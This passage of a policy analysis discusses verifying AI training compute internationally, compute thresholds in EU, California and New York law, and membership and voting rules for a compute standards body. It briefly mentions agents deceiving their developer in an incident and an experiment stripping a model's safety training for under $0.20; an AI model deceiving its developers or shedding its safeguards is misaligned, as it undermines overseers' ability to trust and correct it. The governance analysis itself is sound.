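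*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper by Chinese and Western researchers, is also cautious. It divides the possible methods into those based on oversight, on proof and on infrastructure, and argues that they complement each other. It reports that the methods vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing and discussion with governments and industry. It also stresses that countries must first turn their aims into claims that someone can check. For example, they would need to replace "we develop AI responsibly" with a claim such as "this cluster carried out no undeclared training run above 10²⁶ FLOP between January and March".

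*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from Oxford, reaches a somewhat more optimistic conclusion, that checks on data centres could become workable within a few years if governments made a serious effort. It finds less promise in checks on small, mobile AI devices, such as those in weapons, where detailed rules face severe political obstacles.

How secure the devices must be depends on who might interfere with them. A company that wants to avoid paperwork is much easier to stop than a government with its own chip laboratories. Ansari argues that a device doesn't need to withstand every attack, as long as defeating it costs companies more than complying and an attack by a government leaves evidence of tampering. Opening chips one at a time is too much work for even a government to do to thousands of them, and random inspections would have a fair chance of finding the damage.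 The greater danger is a secret weakness built into every chip at the factory, which would worry China in particular if the meters were inside American chips. Some designers recommend publishing the plans of the security circuits so that anyone can examine them, but China would also need to check that the factory had followed the plans.

Even perfect devices would cover only the chips that contain them. Developers can also spread training across distant sites more easily than before, and companies have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters this way. These models are small by frontier standards, and it is unclear whether the technique will scale to the largest ones. If it does, inspectors will have to compare records from many sites instead of watching a few.

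### Espionage and trade secrets

Companies and governments object to these checks because a company's competitors or a government's enemies might learn something from them. The governments' objection is harder to resolve because their enemies may be members of the institution that does the checking.

Commercial secrecy is a fairly ordinary problem. Tax offices and drug regulators hold valuable secrets about many competing companies, and the companies tolerate it. A closed registry that published only totals would solve much of the problem. Some of the information may also be less sensitive than companies claim. In Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, researchers from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argue that most frontier developers in the United States and China probably know the industry's general technical figures already, so sharing them would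 hardly change the balance between the two countries. This is a good argument for publishing industry-wide figures, but it does not apply to a list of which company rents which cluster, because competitors do not already have that information.

Fear of spying has helped block this kind of agreement before. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered to allow three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspectors were needed because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but they could also spy. The two sides disagreed about other things as well, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests. Daley thinks compute monitoring could face the same problem. To check one training run, an inspector might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The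 answers would also reveal how quickly a country could gather its computing power in an emergency, and which sites work for its armed forces.

Better technology can make sharing data riskier. Daley points out that AI can combine harmless-looking reports with satellite images, hiring and power use to work out a laboratory's schedule. A government also has to consider what future systems might extract from data it shares today. He describes a vicious circle in which fear of spying leads governments to share less, which leaves more doubt about cheating. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying.

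This objection is strong, but it applies much more to some kinds of data than others. Reporting that a large data centre exists reveals little. The number of chips inside is more sensitive, and the list of customers and jobs is more sensitive still. A sensible institution would therefore collect data on chip sales and cluster capacity itself, and leave customer records with national regulators. That arrangement would satisfy allies who trust each other's regulators, but the United States and China would want to check each other's training runs, which would require technology that can confirm a fact without revealing the data behind it.

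Privacy-preserving checks are meant to verify how developers use compute without exposing their secrets. The Oxford report proposes that governments install simple, specialised devices in data centres to record what the chips do. They would also build a data centre, verified by both sides, to examine the records and release only the answer, such as whether a run stayed below the limit. Neither government would see the other's model. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a similar aim of checking a short list of claims while the developer keeps its weights, training data and customer data private. It also reports that leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support work on tools for pacing AI development, so at least some people in the industry want to solve the secrecy problem rather than refuse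 checks because of it.

There is interest in China too. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University writes, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. It can do this for some tasks, but not yet for a whole frontier training run. Zero-knowledge proofs, the purest form of such proof, take far too much extra computation at that scale. Some chips have a protected area that can confirm what software is running while hiding the details from everyone else. But in the research Ansari reviewed, the versions for AI chips did not yet work for jobs spread over several chips, and a frontier run uses thousands.

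Because Daley would not simply trust the technology, he suggests that the country under inspection should be able to check what the inspectors collected, what they kept and whom they told. The institution should also test how much an outsider could deduce by combining many answers. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work across a whole agreement against a determined government. Daley accepts that some information will always leak.

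How much doubt to accept is a political decision. Daley recommends that governments test the equipment together before they negotiate, so that they can base their arguments on measured error rates. An international group of scientists did similar work for the nuclear test ban, spending two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into its monitoring system. AI developers and chip makers could begin with a cluster that contains no secrets, such as a university's. One team could run jobs on it while another tried to use the meters, the electricity bill and the logs to work out which jobs were training and how large they were.

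## What should a compute standard require, and above which threshold?

Accurate compute figures are only useful if somebody has to act on them. The Consortium proposal leaves the content of its standards to be decided later. However, laws in the EU, California and New York already contain many of the duties an international standard could include, and researchers have proposed others.

### Six possible duties

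The least burdensome requirement is notification. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, recommends that a developer notify the regulator once it has decided how much compute to give a model, typically three to four weeks before training begins. The developer would report again after training and when the model is final. The first notice would include the number and type of chips, the expected duration and the expected utilisation, so the regulator could estimate the size of the run. It would reveal little about the model's dangers, because the model would not exist yet. But large runs usually last two to four months, so the regulator would have about three to five months from the first notice to prepare its tests.

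Risk assessment is harder to standardise. Belfield suggests that a developer could submit a structured argument that a planned run is acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear power plants do, and that regulators might later gain the power to refuse permission. But a developer can only guess what an untrained model will be able to do, while an engineer can calculate in advance how hot a reactor will get. A standard could more realistically require a plan listing the tests, their dates and the results that would make the developer stop.

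California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks and what they do about the results, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). But each company chooses its own danger levels, so two companies could get the same test result and one could release its model while the other held back. An international standard would add most by setting common danger levels.

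A standard could use the five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company met the third level, at which a company can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. California requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased models but sets no minimum. Governments share a strong interest in a security minimum, because someone who stole a model could ignore every other requirement in the standard.

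Cloud companies, rather than developers, would have to carry out customer checks. Erben and colleagues find it unclear whether the EU's AI Act gives anyone the authority to require these checks, so an international standard for them would probably need new national laws even in Europe.

A compute standard should set a deadline for reporting incidents and define which incidents count. California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident. New York's RAISE Act, in the bill text published by the New York State Senate, gives them 72 hours. Both require a report within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The definition matters more than the deadline, and both states chose a narrow one. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer that discovered a theft by a foreign intelligence service would not have to report it under this heading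 until somebody got hurt. An incident like the Hugging Face break-in, which injured nobody, would probably count only if the agents had deceived their developer in a way that clearly raised the risk of catastrophe. An international standard should cover thefts and near misses, because other developers can learn from them before anyone is harmed.

The last duty is environmental disclosure. The European Commission planned a method for estimating the energy that AI models use but later gave the task lower priority, according to an internal document described in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Instead of waiting for an agreed method, a compute body could ask owners how much electricity each large cluster draws from the grid, which their meters already record.

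### Drafting one clause

A clause on notification and risk assessment might read:

> A developer that intends to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations shall notify its national regulator at least 30 days before training begins. The count includes all computing that directly changes the model, at every stage of training. Before it releases the model, or uses it widely within the company, the developer shall assess the model's risks and send the regulator the results.

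The word "operations" in this clause covers calculations with whole numbers as well as floating-point ones, as the laws of California and New York do. The EU threshold refers only to floating-point operations, so on a literal reading a developer could lower its total by doing part of the training with whole numbers.

"At every stage" matters because developers usually continue to train a model after the main run. If only the main run counted, a developer could stop it at 9 × 10²⁵ operations, add another 3 × 10²⁵ afterwards and stay below the threshold. California and New York also count this later training.

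"Directly changes the model" leaves out the computing that goes into preparing the training data, which other AI models now often write. The size of this gap can be estimated. Training takes about six operations for each parameter (a number that training adjusts) and each token (a short piece of text), while writing text takes about two. Suppose that a developer trains a model with 300 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens:

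6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations.

If another model of the same size wrote half of the text, that took

2 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (2.5 × 10¹³) = 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

Together they total 1.05 × 10²⁶, so the developer would have to notify the regulator only if the clause counted the writing. Erben and colleagues suggest counting everything that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters, with listed exceptions. They also warn that any such definition encourages developers to design training around it.

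The clause also applies to the developer rather than the cluster's owner, so it would cover the in-house runs that the Consortium proposal misses. But "its national regulator" is ambiguous when a French company trains a model in Malaysia. The drafters would have to choose the regulator in the company's home country or the one where the cluster is located, or require notice to both.

The rule on use "within the company" is stricter than California's reporting rules. In California, a developer publishes its report when it releases a model, and a large developer normally sends the state a summary of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally every three months. A company could therefore use a model in its own research for weeks before the state received anything about it.

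Finally, the clause lets the regulator read the assessment but not stop the release. Adding "and shall not release the model without the regulator's approval" would turn a reporting rule into a licensing requirement, and governments that would accept the clause as it stands might then refuse to join.

### The thresholds now in law

The table compares the three laws. The EU column follows the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* and the summary of duties by Erben and colleagues.

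| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ |
| What counts | Cumulative floating-point operations in training | Whole-number and floating-point operations, including later training | Same as California |
| Duties above it | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Publish a basic report at release; report incidents within 15 days | Publish a basic report at release; report incidents within 72 hours |
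| Extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | None | Publish and follow a safety framework; assess catastrophic risks | Same as California, plus a disclosure statement every two years and a fee |
| Who reviews the figure | The Commission, which can change it | A state department, which advises the legislature each year | The new AI office, which can recommend changes each year from 2028 |

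California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen, and New York's takes effect a year later. A developer would need about 3,200 of the chips in the earlier example to reach the European threshold in 90 days, a tenth of the number needed to reach the American threshold in the same time.

The EU attaches much heavier duties to its lower figure, but developers can contest them. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the developer of a model above 10²⁵ can try to show that the model's capabilities don't pose a systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below 10²⁵ as risky because of its capabilities or impact. The threshold therefore determines whether the developer has to show that a model is safe enough or the Commission has to show that it is risky.

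In the American states, crossing the compute threshold has modest consequences unless the developer also has high revenue. New York's original law, described in A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, instead covered companies that had spent over $100 million on compute, as well as smaller models copied from frontier ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the state then adopted California's revenue test and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the new maximum is 0.2% of that revenue.

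In New York, large developers pay a fee to share the cost of the office that supervises them. The fee is worth copying, because a similar charge could fund some of the work of a compute body that has no budget.

A threshold of 10²⁶ would be the easiest to agree on internationally, since two American states use it and experts have recommended it to the EU. Erben and colleagues argue that the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ captures older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and that a regulator should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They projected that hundreds of models might exceed 10²⁵ by 2026, though their estimates ranged from 25 to about 2,000. In April 2026, tens of models were within months of passing it, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Even that lower number would be more than Erben and colleagues think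 a regulator can examine properly.

### Does training compute still track risk?

A fixed threshold assumes that a model needs a certain amount of compute to become dangerous. That amount keeps falling as developers find more efficient methods. If efficiency improves by a factor of *r* each year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need only 10²⁵ after

log 10 ÷ log *r* years.

This gives about 2.1 years for a threefold yearly improvement and about 1.3 years for a sixfold one. The true rate is uncertain. Ho and colleagues cite a tenfold fall in costs every two years, but part of that fall comes from cheaper chips. If the price of chips halved in that time, better methods account for the remaining factor of five, or about 2.2 a year. Erben and colleagues say that measuring the rate by experiment is prohibitively expensive. Progress may also be faster for some abilities than for others,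 in which case no single rate would fit them all.

The last column of the table shows how many chips a developer would need to reproduce the capability in 90 days if chips got no faster.

| Improvement per year | Time until 10²⁵ is enough | FLOP needed after three years | Chips needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2-fold | 2.9 years | 9 × 10²⁴ | 2,900 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 |
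| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 4.6 × 10²³ | 150 |

At any of these rates, a threshold of 10²⁶ would stop covering today's most dangerous capabilities within a few years. The rate mostly affects who could then build models with those capabilities, because quite a few universities could get 150 chips but far fewer could get 2,900.

Training compute is also becoming a worse guide to which of today's models is the most capable. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model. OpenAI keeps the actual figures secret, and the estimate covers only one pair of models. But it fits Erben and colleagues' concern that developers will keep the same base model and improve it with later training that takes less compute. The EU's threshold would probably still have covered both models, since training GPT-4 had already taken about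 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP could have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

Inference adds to the problem because some models, beginning with OpenAI's o1, give better answers if they compute for longer before replying. A user with many chips can therefore get better answers from a model than its training compute would suggest. None of the three laws counts inference compute.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, transfers some of the large model's abilities at a fraction of the cost. New York's original law covered models distilled from frontier models if the compute cost more than $5 million. The amended law dropped this rule, so it covers a distilled model only if that model's own training used more than 10²⁶ operations.

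Some dangerous changes to a model need hardly any compute. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an experiment in which researchers removed a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. No compute threshold could cover this without also covering practically every computer user. California's and New York's laws also don't cover a company that makes a small change to another developer's frontier model, because they apply only to developers who used more than 10²⁶ operations themselves.

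If a developer distributes a training run across ten sites, the total number of operations stays the same, so a legal duty based on that total still applies. But the regulator is less likely to notice a violation, and a rule based on the size of each cluster might not apply at all.

### Compute as a first filter

Despite these problems, compute has an advantage over other measures because a developer knows how much it will use before training begins. A regulator can then find out about the model before anyone can steal or misuse it. Belfield points out that people often discover a model's capabilities only after training it, or even after releasing it.

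Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute is currently the most suitable measure for deciding which models deserve further scrutiny. Erben and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, adding that outsiders can check compute without seeing a company's secrets and that, because compute is so expensive, the rules fall on companies that can afford to comply. The two studies are not independent, because Lennart Heim co-wrote both. He also co-wrote the work with Sastry that much of the wider case relies on.

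They would use compute only to choose which models to examine, much as a tax office selects large companies for audit without assuming that they cheat. Mistakes are acceptable in such a filter as long as they do little harm. The developer of a harmless model that is selected fills in a form and perhaps runs some unnecessary tests. But the regulator needs another way to find dangerous models that the filter misses, such as the Commission's power to classify models below the threshold.

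It makes sense, then, for compute alone to trigger only light duties. Notification, basic security and a plan for testing could apply to every run above 10²⁶ operations. More burdensome duties, such as protection against foreign intelligence services or a delay before release, could depend on the test results. This arrangement relies on tests that nobody fully trusts, but a regulator could partly compensate by requiring strong security until the tests are finished.

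The filter will also lose its value if compute stops predicting capability. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute, since the developer may have lied. But an honest developer with a better method could get the same result. The more often that happens, the less a regulator can learn from comparing a model's performance with its reported compute.

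### The alternatives and their costs

California's law lists useful tests for any threshold: it should be simple, developers should be able to tell before training whether it covers them, and outsiders should be able to verify it. No alternative meets all three tests as well as a fixed amount of compute does, but some would cover dangers that a compute threshold misses.

The most obvious response to better methods is to lower the threshold. If efficiency triples every year, the threshold would have to fall from 10²⁶ to about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years to cover the same capabilities. Regulators would then have to deal with far more developers, and with old models that were trained inefficiently and are no longer impressive. Erben and colleagues note that the law might need to exempt models based on when they were developed. Drafters could also exempt academic research, as New York does, but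 the standard would then not cover dangerous models trained by universities.

Regulators who want to supervise only the frontier would instead raise the threshold. Erben and colleagues suggest keeping it at a tenth of the largest known training run. The compute used in the largest runs has been growing four- to fivefold a year. If the threshold rose fourfold a year, it would go from 10²⁶ to 6.4 × 10²⁷ in three years. If training efficiency improved threefold a year, matching today's 10²⁶ models would by then take about 1/1,700 of the threshold, so almost anyone who wanted to build such a model could do so without telling a regulator. This is acceptable only if society has learned to cope with such models by then, for instance because defenders use better AI to fix the weaknesses that attackers exploit. That may happen with cyberattacks, but it is less likely with biological weapons, because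 vaccines take longer to make than software patches.

A capability trigger would apply a duty when tests show that a model can do something dangerous, such as give expert help with a biological weapon. It is the most direct approach and would not go out of date as methods improve. But somebody would have to test every model to find out which are covered, and the results would come after training. Developers would also have a reason to test carelessly, since finding nothing would spare them further duties. A capability trigger therefore works better as a second step, after a compute threshold has been used to choose which models to test.

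Rules could apply to large developers instead of large models, with size measured by revenue. Revenue is easy to check, and a rule that covered everything a company makes would include its distilled models and any later training that uses little compute. However, a start-up with billions of dollars from investors may have little revenue. In California, such a start-up would have to publish a basic report and disclose incidents if it trained a model with 10²⁶ operations, but it would not need a safety framework. A government laboratory might have no revenue, so a revenue test would leave a serious gap in an international standard. A test based on total spending on compute, like New York's original one, would cover both. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators raised the state's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million as part of a set of changes meant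 to satisfy opponents.

CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a study for the European Commission's research centre that proposes measuring a model's systemic risk by how many people use it. This would suit harms that grow with the number of users, such as bias or mass persuasion, but would not help with a secret military model or a thief who needs only one copy.

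Limits on cluster size are the easiest to verify, but a developer can get around them by running a smaller cluster for longer. Erben and colleagues think a training run is unlikely to last more than a year, so governments would have to limit each cluster to about 8,000 chips to rule out a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. That would also restrict cloud companies that only run finished models, and hospitals and climate researchers who rent from them. Requiring owners to report clusters of that size would be much less burdensome than banning them.

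### Who should revise the figure, and how often?

The EU's experience shows that a regulator with the power to change a threshold may not use it. The Commission can amend the 10²⁵ figure by itself "when necessary". Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany pressed for a higher figure to help their own companies, and that the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to a revision, and the official text of July still contained the 10²⁵ figure.

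California cannot change its threshold quickly, because a change requires a new law. Its Department of Technology must recommend any changes by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. An earlier draft of the current law would have let the Attorney General adjust who was covered, but legislators removed that power.

Erben and colleagues recommend reviewing the threshold twice a year, looking at how many models it covers, how much new models have improved and how fast efficiency is rising. Reviews that frequent are sensible, but the threshold itself should probably change less often. If efficiency triples each year, it improves by a factor of about 1.7 in six months, which is less than the twofold error that can arise when outsiders estimate a model's compute. Developers also plan large runs months ahead, so a new threshold should apply only to runs that begin some time after it is announced.

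An international body could let a technical committee set the threshold, which would be fast and well informed. But the threshold also determines which companies bear the costs, and governments may not accept unelected experts deciding that. A vote of all members would have more authority, but each government would be tempted to support a threshold just high enough to exempt its own developers, much as France and Germany wanted relief for theirs.

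The existing standards bodies have a ready-made but slow procedure. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) share a committee on AI, in which national delegations have equal votes and decide by consensus, and industry leads the work. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) reports that these bodies typically revise a standard every five years, although a committee can start sooner. If efficiency tripled every year, it would increase 243-fold in five years. ISO and IEC are also poorly suited to publishing safety rules because they charge for most of their standards.

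The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, has 194 member states according to its *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), whereas the ISO/IEC committee has 48 participating members. But critics say the ITU's weak procedures have let through poor or politically motivated proposals, and several major American companies have left. Erben and colleagues found that no standard method exists for counting operations. ISO and IEC are better suited to writing one, since the method would change less often than the threshold.

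The national AI safety institutes are better placed to recommend the threshold itself because they employ technical experts, belong to governments and already test models. The 2024 study of their role suggests that a group of institutes from allied countries could set safety thresholds quickly, but would have low legitimacy because most of the world would have no part in it. These assessments are the judgement of researchers who favour a larger role for the institutes, and are not based on how any group has performed.

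A compute body could combine these procedures. The institutes would review the evidence every six months and propose a new threshold at most once a year. Small changes, say up to a factor of three in either direction, would take effect unless a majority of members objected, as with ICAO's aviation standards. Larger changes would need a vote, and the result would bind every member without ratification, like an adjustment under the Montreal Protocol. New duties would still need each government's consent, so agreeing to send notices would not bind a country to a licensing system.

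## Who should belong, and how should members decide?

Any procedure for revising a threshold depends on who has a vote. A body that sets compute standards needs the countries that have the compute, but the list of members would differ depending on whether it counts the countries that host AI chips, own them or make them.

### Hosts, owners and makers

The United States hosts most of the world's AI compute. An October 2026 estimate on Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page, based on customs records and domestic production figures, is that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves about 18% for everyone else. Counts of known clusters, such as the one the UN's scientific panel used, give China a slightly larger share. In Epoch AI's May 2025 count, Germany, Japan and France, traditional leaders in supercomputing, had only marginal shares.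 The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that such data understate China's capacity because they include only verified systems. China's share could still be overstated if these counts miss even more clusters elsewhere.

American companies probably own slightly more of the world's AI compute than the United States hosts, because five of them hold about 71% and others, such as CoreWeave, own chips that they rent out. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about 25%. Chinese companies together own just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rent abroad. In a separate report, Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, most likely about 660,000. Adding 660,000 would raise China's share to about 8% of a world stock of about 20 million H100 equivalents.

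Taiwan leads in chip manufacturing. TSMC makes over 90% of the most advanced chips used in AI, according to DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (2026). TSMC began production at a US expansion in 2025, but the supply chain still depends on Taiwan, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). China makes some of its own AI chips, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. China looks stronger in figures for the whole chip industry. Focus Taiwan reports that China's SMIC had 5.4% of the world market for contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026, close behind Samsung of South Korea with 5.9%, but most of those chips are not for AI.

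The rankings differ because one chip can count toward several countries. For example, TSMC might make a chip in Taiwan that an American company buys and installs in Malaysia, and that a Chinese developer then rents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes rented chips to the cloud company and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. Ranking countries by who uses the chips would therefore produce yet another order.

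Two governments can claim authority over the same data centre, which affects membership. The host country can claim it because the building is on its territory, and the operator's home country because the company is one of its nationals. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, examined 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total investment. Chinese companies accounted for 5%. The estimate is rough because it uses investment as a stand-in for compute, and the operators behind 36% of the investment are unknown. Even so, a rule that applied to American companies abroad could cover a large part of the compute that the United States doesn't host. The Centre for Future Generations would base the Consortium's reporting duty on clusters in member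 states, so its drafters would have to add a duty for companies based in those states to cover their clusters elsewhere.

### Four possible memberships

The table compares four groups by the compute they host. The ratings come from *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, which assesses three groups of countries that could write AI safety standards.

| Membership | Share of compute hosted | Most similar group in the 2024 paper | Speed | Legitimacy |
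|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | 72% to 90% | Signatories of the Seoul Declaration | High | Low |
| United States and China | About 82% | United States and China, possibly with the Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium |
| G20 | 82% to almost 100% | None | Not rated | Not rated |
| All UN members | Almost 100% | Globally inclusive | Low | High |

The ranges depend on which countries host the 18% of compute outside the United States and China. The G7's share is probably near the bottom of its range, because Germany, Japan and France had so little compute in 2025. This means the United States probably hosts nearly all of the G7's compute. The other six members would add political weight and some enforcement, but without the United States they would have very little compute to regulate.

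The Seoul signatories are the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the European Union, which all signed a declaration on AI safety in May 2024. They would be a better founding group than the G7 alone, because they also include South Korea and (through the EU) the Netherlands, which are both important to the chip supply chain. According to the 2024 paper, this group is best suited to setting safety thresholds because its members have similar values and a similar tolerance for risk.

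A US–China core would cover more compute with fewer governments than any other option, but the two governments distrust each other. China might refuse to join a forum made up mainly of American allies, and the United States suspects China of trying to manipulate international organisations. The paper suggests that the two countries' institutes could meet without other countries, and recommends starting with standards that build trust, such as plans for responding to incidents. Two-country talks would be quicker, but every other country would have to accept rules that two rivals had agreed in private.

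The G20 would be a reasonable compromise on membership, since it includes China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia but has only 21 members. However, it decides by consensus, so the United States and China could block each other's proposals, and any of the other 19 members could also block a decision.

The paper's globally inclusive group is the ISO/IEC committee on AI. The paper rates the other two groups' expertise as high but the committee's as low, because most of its delegates come from general standards organisations. The UN has several times as many members as the committee and would probably be slower still. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, argue that the UN should lead anyway, because only it can bring together every government, the companies and the people AI affects. They report that existing international initiatives on AI governance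 leave out 118 countries. But the UN's forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, meets for two days a year, has no new money from the regular budget and may not negotiate treaties. It could discuss a compute standard, but another body would have to write it.

None of the four groups includes Taiwan, which is not a member of the UN. Its absence would be a serious gap if a body relied on chip makers' sales reports, or on selling chips only to countries that comply. The World Trade Organization solved a similar problem by admitting Taiwan as a "separate customs territory", so China and Taiwan both belong. A compute body could also admit economies instead of states, though China might demand concessions in return for agreeing.

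### Should it start small?

The main argument for starting small is that fewer governments have fewer interests to reconcile, so they can agree sooner. Delay matters because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page. If that growth continued for five years, the time between the climate convention and the Kyoto Protocol, the computing power sold each quarter would be almost 100 times as large (2.5⁵ ≈ 98). A club that agreed on standards in one year would face only a 2.5-fold increase. The FATF, another club that began with the G7, shows that a small group's rules can spread.

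However, the number of members is a poor guide to how easily they will agree. In a G7 compute body, one country would have nearly all the clusters, and several of the others would mainly want access to them. Those seven governments could take longer to agree than 20 governments that all had similar amounts of compute.

One objection to a small club is that it would make rules for people who had no say in them. Defenders can reply that the rules would bind only members, and that a standard for huge training runs would require nothing of countries without large clusters. Camelli and de Mooij cite a UN agency's finding that more than 150 countries have no AI computing hubs. But the rules could still affect those countries. If American cloud companies had to check their customers, they would also have to check a university in Kenya that rented their chips. A club that restricted chip sales would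 affect outsiders even more.

Leaving countries out can also change which issues the rules address. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) observes that international initiatives have paid more attention to AI's dangers than to its benefits, possibly because policymakers from poorer countries have had little part in them. Sastry and colleagues similarly found that a few countries in the Global North were doing most of the work on compute governance.

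The other objection is that a club without China leaves out the country whose training runs most worry its members. Countries that dislike an institution can also work through a friendlier one or found a rival, which Carnegie thinks is especially likely between the United States and China. President Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the G7 published its Hiroshima principles. Two bodies with different compute thresholds would recreate the divergent national rules that an international standard is supposed to replace.

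Supporters of a small start reply that the club can admit China later, or submit its finished standards to the ISO/IEC committee. This is only partly convincing, because a government that joins late has to accept a text that its rivals wrote. The founders could make the offer more credible by having their first standards expire after, say, three years unless all the members at that time vote on whether to renew them. The founders would risk losing rules they liked, but China would have a reason to join before the vote. Carnegie also considers it prudent that Britain invited China to the first AI Safety Summit. Inviting China to comment on drafts would be a similarly modest step.

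The work may not require a single group of members. Carnegie expects several overlapping institutions, and the 2024 paper proposes that its three groups work in parallel. For compute, the Seoul signatories could set a threshold for themselves while the United States and China worked out how to check each other's largest clusters. The ISO/IEC committee could standardise how everyone counts operations, since countries can agree on a counting method without agreeing on an acceptable level of risk.

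### Four ways to decide

Under **consensus**, a decision passes if no member insists on objecting. Members are likely to apply what they agree on, but any member can hold up a decision or demand something in return for dropping its objection.

**Weighted voting** gives some members more votes than others. In the International Monetary Fund, a country's votes depend largely on how much money it puts in. The United States has about a sixth of the votes, and the most important decisions need 85%, so it can block them on its own. A compute body could weight votes by how much compute each country has, on the grounds that the countries with the most clusters bear most of the cost of a standard.

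If votes were weighted by compute, members would dispute how to measure it. China has just over 5% of the world's compute by ownership and about 10% by location. *Compute Forecast*, from the forecasting project Europe 2031, puts China at around 11% using the same ownership data but measuring the chips' electricity use instead of their speed. China could therefore double its votes by persuading the other members to measure electricity use. Weighted votes would also give governments a reason to declare their clusters, which would help a registry, but would reward countries for building more clusters.

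A **board with reserved seats**, like the IAEA's, makes decisions on behalf of a larger membership. A compute body's board might have 15 seats, with five for the countries that host the most compute and ten for elected members, including five without large clusters. A board of that size could meet often. But if nobody had a veto, the ten elected members could outvote the five countries with most of the compute.

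A **double majority** requires a proposal to pass two tests. In the EU, most laws need the support of 55% of the member states, representing at least 65% of the population. Tightening limits under the Montreal Protocol likewise requires majorities of both richer and poorer countries.

### A vote on a lower threshold

Imagine a compute body with 20 members. The United States hosts 72% of the members' total compute, China hosts 10%, and the other 18 members host 1% each. Someone proposes lowering the notification threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP. The United States votes in favour because it wants to hear about smaller runs abroad, and seven small members join it. China and the other 11 vote against.

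Suppose first that votes are proportional to compute and a proposal needs two-thirds of them to pass. The United States has 72% of the votes and the other supporters have 7%, so the proposal passes with 79% and the threshold falls, even though 12 of the 20 members are opposed. The United States could have passed the proposal alone.

Now suppose the body uses a double majority, so a proposal needs support from more than half of the members and from members with more than half of the compute. The supporters still have 79% of the compute, but they are only eight of the 20 members, so the proposal fails.

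| Who votes against | Weighted vote, two-thirds needed | Double majority |
|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | Blocks: the others have 28% | Blocks: the others have 28% |
| China alone | Cannot block | Cannot block |
| China and nine small members | Cannot block: they have 19% | Block: only ten members remain |
| All 18 small members | Cannot block: they have 18% | Block: only two members remain |

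Weighting votes directly by compute would therefore let the United States make the body's decisions alone. The double majority is much fairer to the small members, but it would still let the United States, and not China, block any proposal alone. If the compute test required more than 90% instead of more than half, China could do so too. Both countries might insist on this. It would give equal protection to the two countries most affected by a threshold, but the threshold would then change only when they agreed, and it would become less useful in the meantime as training methods improved.

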